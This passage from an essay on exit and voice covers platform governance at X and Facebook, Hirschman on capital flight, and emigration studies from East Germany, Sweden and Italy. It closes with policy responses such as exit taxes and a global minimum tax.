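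Utah's legislature responded to the privacy problem with the *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), which take effect in July 2027. A company will need other people's consent before it includes their data in a user's social graph, and their replies to her posts will no longer count as part of the graph. The changes protect those people but make the law less useful to her. If only 30 of her 100 contacts answer the request for consent, she may arrive at the new network with only those 30.

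The amendments also state that no company has to receive data. If a user left X, the company would have to let her new service read posts by contacts who agreed, but it would not have to show those contacts her posts.

### Votes and appeals

Users who stay have sometimes had a vote. On 18 December 2022 Twitter banned posts that promoted accounts on Mastodon, Instagram and other rivals, which would have made it harder for people to find one another after leaving. It withdrew the rule within a day, after an outcry, and Musk promised votes on major policy changes. He then asked users to vote on whether he should step down as head of the company, and 57.5 per cent of the 17.5 million votes were in favour. Musk appointed a new chief executive six months later, but he kept ownership and control of the product, and users never got a regular vote on policy.

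Facebook had tried a more formal system. From 2009 its users could vote on policy changes, but the result was binding only if 30 per cent of them took part. In 2012 the company proposed to abolish the system. About 88 per cent of voters opposed the changes, but Facebook went ahead because fewer than 700,000 of its billion users had voted, short of the 300 million required. Few users had much reason to read the documents, so the threshold made the vote close to meaningless.

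A user can appeal a platform's decision without others taking part. The EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to X although the gatekeeper rules do not, requires a platform to explain why it removed a post or suspended an account and to consider the user's complaint. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions do not bind the platform. An appeal can correct a mistake even for someone who has no intention of leaving and no followers whom the company would miss. However, it covers only whether the platform applied its rules properly to that user, and does not give her a say in the rules, which the owner writes.

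## Whether departures weaken those who stay

Critics of tech elites fear that most people will end up with as little say over powerful firms as X's users have over X, because founders can leave any place that tries to restrain them.

1. People who leave, or could easily leave, have more influence than those who stay.
2. When they go, the pressure for reform weakens, and when they threaten to go, governments make concessions to them.
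3. Nothing makes up for what the stayers lose.
4. Stayers are therefore less able to hold powerful firms to account.

Few people would deny that tech elites have more influence than their neighbours, but the critics' argument treats two different harms as one. When a founder who would have campaigned for better schools leaves, those who stay lose an ally, as they do when the keen parents leave in Hirschman's school example. With a founder who campaigned against regulation, the harm would come from the concessions he wins by threatening to go, not from his absence. The claim that nothing makes up for the loss is the most open to doubt, because in some countries the people who stayed seem to have become better organised after others left. Most of the research concerns emigration from states, so it tests the critics' argument only indirectly.

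### Money that can cross a border

Hirschman (1978) recounts in *Exit, Voice, and the State* that several eighteenth-century writers welcomed merchants' ability to move their money abroad. Montesquieu admired the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let a trader hold wealth as paper and send it to another country. He admired it because a ruler could no longer seize such wealth at will and so had to govern more wisely than he might have liked. Adam Smith observed that a landowner belongs to the country where his land lies, whereas the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world" and would leave if tax inspectors pried into his affairs.

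Two centuries later, Hirschman thought this mobility had become a menace. Capital still sometimes fled from arbitrary rulers, but it often fled from governments that wanted to tax the privileges of the rich or share the gains of growth more fairly. Even when capital flight did not stop such reforms, it made them more expensive. He concluded that it damaged "the capability of capitalism to reform itself".

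Both views can be right. Suppose a merchant with a fortune of 100 million leaves whenever a measure would cost him more than moving. If moving would cost him 20 million, because he would lose his house and most of his customers, he will leave if a ruler tries to seize half his fortune but stay if the ruler taxes him 5 million for schools. If moving costs only 2 million, he will leave over the school tax too. He compares only the two sums, whether or not the measure is just. Mobility therefore protects people from confiscation first, and begins to block ordinary taxes as moving gets cheaper.

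Hirschman expected capital flight to be less effective in the largest and most powerful countries, whose capitalists feel they have nowhere else to go. They would use voice instead, trying to influence public opinion and policy. He also expected them to make concessions, since defenders of capitalism would want to show that it could reform itself. American founders have taken up lobbying and campaign finance. Concessions are harder to see in the campaign against California's billionaire tax, though a state is much easier to leave than a country.

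He also objected that differences in wealth make foot voting unequal. He suggested that the forest peoples of central Brazil and central Africa might come closest to the free-market economist's ideal, because a family that disliked its chief could join another band. In American cities, race as well as income limited who could move, and he blamed this unequal access to exit for ghettos and urban ruin.

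Governments that lose people may respond differently. In Ireland in the late 1950s, about 15 in every thousand residents emigrated each year, mostly to Britain. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the country adopted an economic plan meant to keep people at home. Fewer left in the 1960s, though Hirschman was unsure whether to credit the plan or Britain's worsening economy. East Germany was also losing people quickly, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall.

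### Flight and protest in East Germany

After building the Wall, the East German government could decide who left. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, which draws on more than 20,000 pages of files on emigration applications, found that active opponents were more likely to get permission, although the state also punished them for applying. Pensioners could also leave more easily, but professionals had more difficulty. The government was getting rid of critics and keeping people whose skills it needed, which largely fits Hirschman's theory.

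In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans began to leave in large numbers. Protesters marched in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September. According to the political economist Lohmann, turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Wall fell a few days later. Some demonstrators had shouted that they wanted to get out, and others had shouted "we're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean "although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us".

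In earlier work, Hirschman had mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), he accepted that they had worked together to bring down the regime in East Germany.

In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), the sociologist Steven Pfaff argues that exit encourages protest up to a point and weakens it after that. Mass flight from East Germany showed people at home that many others were as discontented as they were, and gave them an occasion to protest. But each departure also removed a friend or colleague who might have marched with them. Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim had found this pattern in a 2003 comparison of East German counties.

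A toy calculation gives the same shape. Let x be the share of a town's people who leave, and suppose the willingness of the rest to protest rises in proportion to x. Since only 1 − x remain, total protest is proportional to x(1 − x), which is 0.09 if a tenth of the town leaves, 0.25 if half does, and 0.09 again if nine tenths do. In a real town, the turning point would come much sooner if the best organisers left first.

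A slower and more selective emigration seems to have had the opposite effect. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* examines an earlier reform in which outside pressure forced East Germany to issue more exit visas. The resulting emigration reduced participation in the 1989 revolution, although letting some people go also made others want to leave, which offset part of the reduction. The regime had reason to welcome the gradual departure of troublemakers, but a crowd at the border was a public sign that it was in trouble.

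### Sweden and Italy

Between 1860 and 1920 about 1.3 million people, roughly a quarter of the population, left Sweden, mainly for the United States. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz 2018) compares about 2,400 municipalities to see how this emigration affected politics at home. A simple comparison could mislead, since a harsh local landlord might both drive people abroad and keep unions out. The study therefore relies on severe frosts between 1864 and 1867, which ruined harvests and set off the first wave of departures. Leaving was cheaper for people who lived near Gothenburg or Malmö, the main emigration ports. The study controls for the separate effects of frost and distance, and uses only the additional emigration that occurred where frost struck close to a port.

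This early difference lasted for decades because emigrants sent tickets home to their relatives. The study estimates that doubling a municipality's emigration raised membership of the labour movement (the unions and the Social Democratic Party) by 2.3 percentage points, enough to lift an average municipality to the 90th percentile. Ten per cent more emigration raised participation in the 1909 general strike by 0.32 points, turnout in national elections by about 0.8 points and the left's share of the vote by 1.2 points.

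Municipalities that lost more people to emigration also spent more on welfare, even in 1918, when rich residents could still cast up to 40 times as many local votes as poor ones. Karadja, in *Can emigration lead to political change in poor countries*, thinks elites may have been making concessions. Employers could dismiss and blacklist union members, but a worker with relatives in America could emigrate if that happened. Emigration also seems to have raised wages and led farms to use more machinery, so the threat to leave may explain only part of the higher spending.

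The finding is still in dispute. Pettersson-Lidbom (2020), in a comment on *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, pointed out that about 30 per cent of Swedish emigrants are missing from the data. This would bias the estimates if the missing share varied with frost and distance, for example because people near Gothenburg could leave unrecorded more easily. If every municipality had missed the same share, the data would still show their relative emigration correctly.

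Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, reported two tests that showed no such bias. They also objected that one of his corrections removed most of the variation their method needs. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) added criticisms, including that the study ignored migration within Sweden, and maintained that correcting any one problem makes the effect disappear. The Swedish case therefore shows how emigration could strengthen the people who stay, but it is weak evidence that it did.

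Evidence from Italy suggests that departures do weaken those who stay. *Does emigration delay political change?* (Anelli and Peri, 2017) studies the Italians who left during the slump after the 2008 financial crisis. It uses towns' long-standing links with countries whose economies were doing better to predict how many people each town would lose. Where more people left, the share of young people, women and graduates among local politicians grew more slowly. Fewer residents took part in politics, parties that opposed the status quo won a smaller share of the vote, and the town council was more likely to be dismissed.

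The Swedish emigrants were often poor and lacked a vote, so the opposition lost few votes when they left, and over half a century their emigration made it possible for relatives to follow. The young Italians who left could already vote and stand for office, and the effects of losing them showed in their towns within a few years. Italians also had the right to work anywhere in the European Union before the slump, so these departures may have added less to the options of those who stayed.

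A study of an earlier emigration supports the idea that motives matter. More than a million Germans left for the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice: Germany, 1848–1933* finds that places that lost more people in those years later gave more votes to the Nazi Party, whereas economic emigration before and after had no such effect. The link is hard to interpret because much else could have changed in those places over eighty years, but Hirschman would predict it if the people who left after 1848 were the most committed democrats.

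All these studies infer what stayers thought from how many of their neighbours left. *Emigration as an Electoral Issue* objects that people may not notice local emigration, or may not connect it with politics in the way researchers assume.

### Why founders are unusual emigrants

Emigration may have strengthened the Swedish workers who stayed because emigrants could help others leave. A farmhand who settled in Minnesota, for example, could pay for his sister's ticket. This mechanism is missing when Larry Page spends most of his time in Florida, because his absence does not make his former neighbours any better able to leave California.

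An owner's departure may even have the opposite economic effect to a farmhand's. When farmhands leave, those who stay are scarcer and can ask for higher wages, but when an owner takes capital or a company away, employers compete less for local workers. The Scandinavian tax records suggest that this effect is small for a whole country, but it could be severe in a town with one large employer.

A farmhand also lost nearly all his influence in Sweden when he emigrated, while a founder can keep most of his. Besides financing campaigns from another state, he can go on choosing his company's directors if his shares carry enough votes. Elon Musk moved from California to Texas in 2020 and bought Twitter, then based in San Francisco, two years later. (Moving abroad and giving up citizenship costs more influence, because American law bars most foreigners from donating to campaigns.)

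Those who stay might benefit in one respect if a departing founder did fall silent. Hirschman noticed that many European states extended the vote while large numbers of people were emigrating, and suggested that governments felt safer doing so because many of the discontented had left. Similarly, a state might find it easier to regulate technology companies if their owners really took their money and lobbyists elsewhere.

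A founder's move also does not by itself put his company beyond the reach of the law. Google still has to obey California's employment and privacy laws wherever Page lives, just as OpenAI must obey European law to serve European customers. The critics' conclusion about accountability is stronger where a company's own exit changes the rules, as when Delaware tried to keep companies from leaving by weakening shareholders' rights. But most of the emigration studies concern the accountability of a government or a local employer, and none measures whether residents can restrain a global company.

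### Giving the weak a way out

Some political theorists think the problem is that too few people can leave. Mark Warren argued in *Voting with Your Feet* (2011) that the right and the means to leave can be an effective source of power that takes little effort to use, particularly for people without a voice. A worker who can afford to resign can get her manager to take her seriously without winning a vote. Warren wanted democracies to design options for leaving as carefully as elections, and thought these options could encourage voice as well as replace it.

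Robert Taylor reached a similar view in *Exit Left* (2017), starting from republicanism, the tradition that defines freedom as not living under anyone else's arbitrary power. He wants the state to actively increase competition and help people leave bad marriages, jobs and places, for example by paying part of the cost of retraining or moving.

In the game by Clark and colleagues, the town ignored the resident with a mortgage and ageing parents because her exit value was −0.4. A moving grant from the national government worth 0.6 to her would raise her exit value to 0.2 and make her threat to leave credible. A town that valued her at L = 2 would then give way, and she would end up with 0.8 after subtracting the 0.2 cost of voice. The government would not have to pay the grant, because she would stay. A town that valued her at only 0.5 would let her go, and she would be better off by 0.2.

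Schoppa objects that Warren, like Clark and colleagues, overlooks the power people gain when none of them can leave. Neighbours and workmates usually organise through ties that take years to form, and those ties weaken if people keep moving. The objection is persuasive for a settled town facing a new chemical plant, but less so for a worker whose boss is cheating her, because she might wait a long time for her colleagues to organise.

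The left-libertarian version of exit has a longer history than Silicon Valley's. An essay from C4SS, an anarchist think tank, treats Marx's *Das Kapital* as a study of workers who have no real way to leave, and much of feminism as a struggle to give women one. In the nineteenth century, socialists built their own welfare systems so that workers would depend less on employers. The essay argues that the left should take up exit again, but warns that leaving cannot solve problems that follow people wherever they go, such as pollution.

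Carson, Yarvin's anarchist critic, accepts that getting around a bad law is often easier than changing it. But workplaces, power grids and shared housing each need a single policy that everyone there must live with. Carson argues in *Exit and Voice* that unless the people affected can vote on that policy, the owner decides and the rest must submit or leave. Better exit options for workers therefore would not settle who sets the safety rules for those who stay. They would also do little for people who never joined a company but live with the effects of what it does, such as the fishermen at Boca Chica.

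### Exit taxes

Other proposals would let people leave but make them pay more toward the losses their departure causes others. An exit tax taxes an emigrant as if she had sold her assets on the day she left. The American version applies to some people who give up their citizenship, including those with at least 2 million dollars. Supporters see it as payment for the courts, schools and roads the owner was using while her assets gained value.

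The tax makes a founder more like Montesquieu's merchant, whom the expense of moving deterred from fleeing a modest tax. How much it deters a founder depends on when he plans to sell his shares. Someone with a billion dollars of unsold gains would owe the United States about $238 million on leaving. If he planned to sell next year anyway, he loses little by paying now. If he planned to keep the shares until he died, leaving costs him the full amount, because American law cancels the income tax on the gain at death.

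The exit tax collects less from people who leave before their shares rise in value. Eduardo Saverin, a co-founder of Facebook, gave up his American citizenship in 2011, the year before the company went public, so the tax did not apply to the later growth in his shares. Founders also complain that they would have to sell shares to pay tax on money they have not received. Governments can let them pay over several years, as Norway does. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled against a French exit tax on unsold shares, partly because France demanded security from people who wanted to postpone payment.

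Another objection is that a later government could abuse an exit tax. Germany introduced a "flight tax" in 1931 to stop capital leaving during a financial crisis, and the Nazis then used it to strip Jews of their property as they fled. A tax confined to very large gains, with nothing due before departure, would be harder to abuse in this way, but it would still be on the books if a worse government took office.

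American states would also have trouble adopting one, because the Supreme Court protects the right to move between states. In 2020 Rob Bonta, then a California legislator, proposed a yearly wealth tax that people would have kept paying, in shrinking amounts, for up to ten years after they left the state. It did not pass, so no court had to decide whether California could tax former residents this way.

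### Common minimums and taxation by citizenship

Governments can also reduce the gains from leaving by agreeing on a minimum standard. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. Suppose a company reports $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. It pays $5 million there, and under the basic rule its home country can collect roughly another $10 million, so moving the profit saves it nothing.

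A minimum tax only works if the important countries keep to it. The Trump administration objected to other governments taxing American companies this way, and in January 2026 participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main rules. This is close to what Hirschman predicted for large countries. Companies that could no longer escape a rule by moving had reason to seek their government's help in changing it, and their government was powerful enough to succeed.

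Libertarians object more fundamentally that if every government applies the same rule, nobody can escape a bad one, and Montesquieu's restraint on rulers disappears. Poorer countries may also want low taxes to attract investors who would otherwise choose a richer place. A low minimum partly meets both concerns, because governments can still compete above it. Such a minimum is easier to defend for taxes on very large companies than for, say, drug approval, where countries may learn from one another's experiments.

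Taxation by citizenship, which the United States already practises, goes further because the obligation follows the person. Americans abroad get credit for most of the foreign income tax they pay. The system also needs an exit tax, since a founder could otherwise escape by renouncing his citizenship. It burdens people it was not meant for, such as a nurse in France who was born in Boston, left as a baby and must still file American tax returns. A country adopting this system could limit it to the very rich, or to some years after they leave.

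Eritrea, which also taxes its citizens abroad, shows how an authoritarian government can misuse this power. In 2011 the United Nations Security Council told it to stop using extortion and threats of violence to collect the tax from emigrants, many of whom had fled the government.

Taxation by citizenship also cannot help California keep taxing billionaires who move away. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, Americans are citizens of the state they live in, so a founder who moves to Nevada is no longer a citizen of California. Congress could tax him in either state, but California would recover its lost revenue only if Congress shared the money with it.
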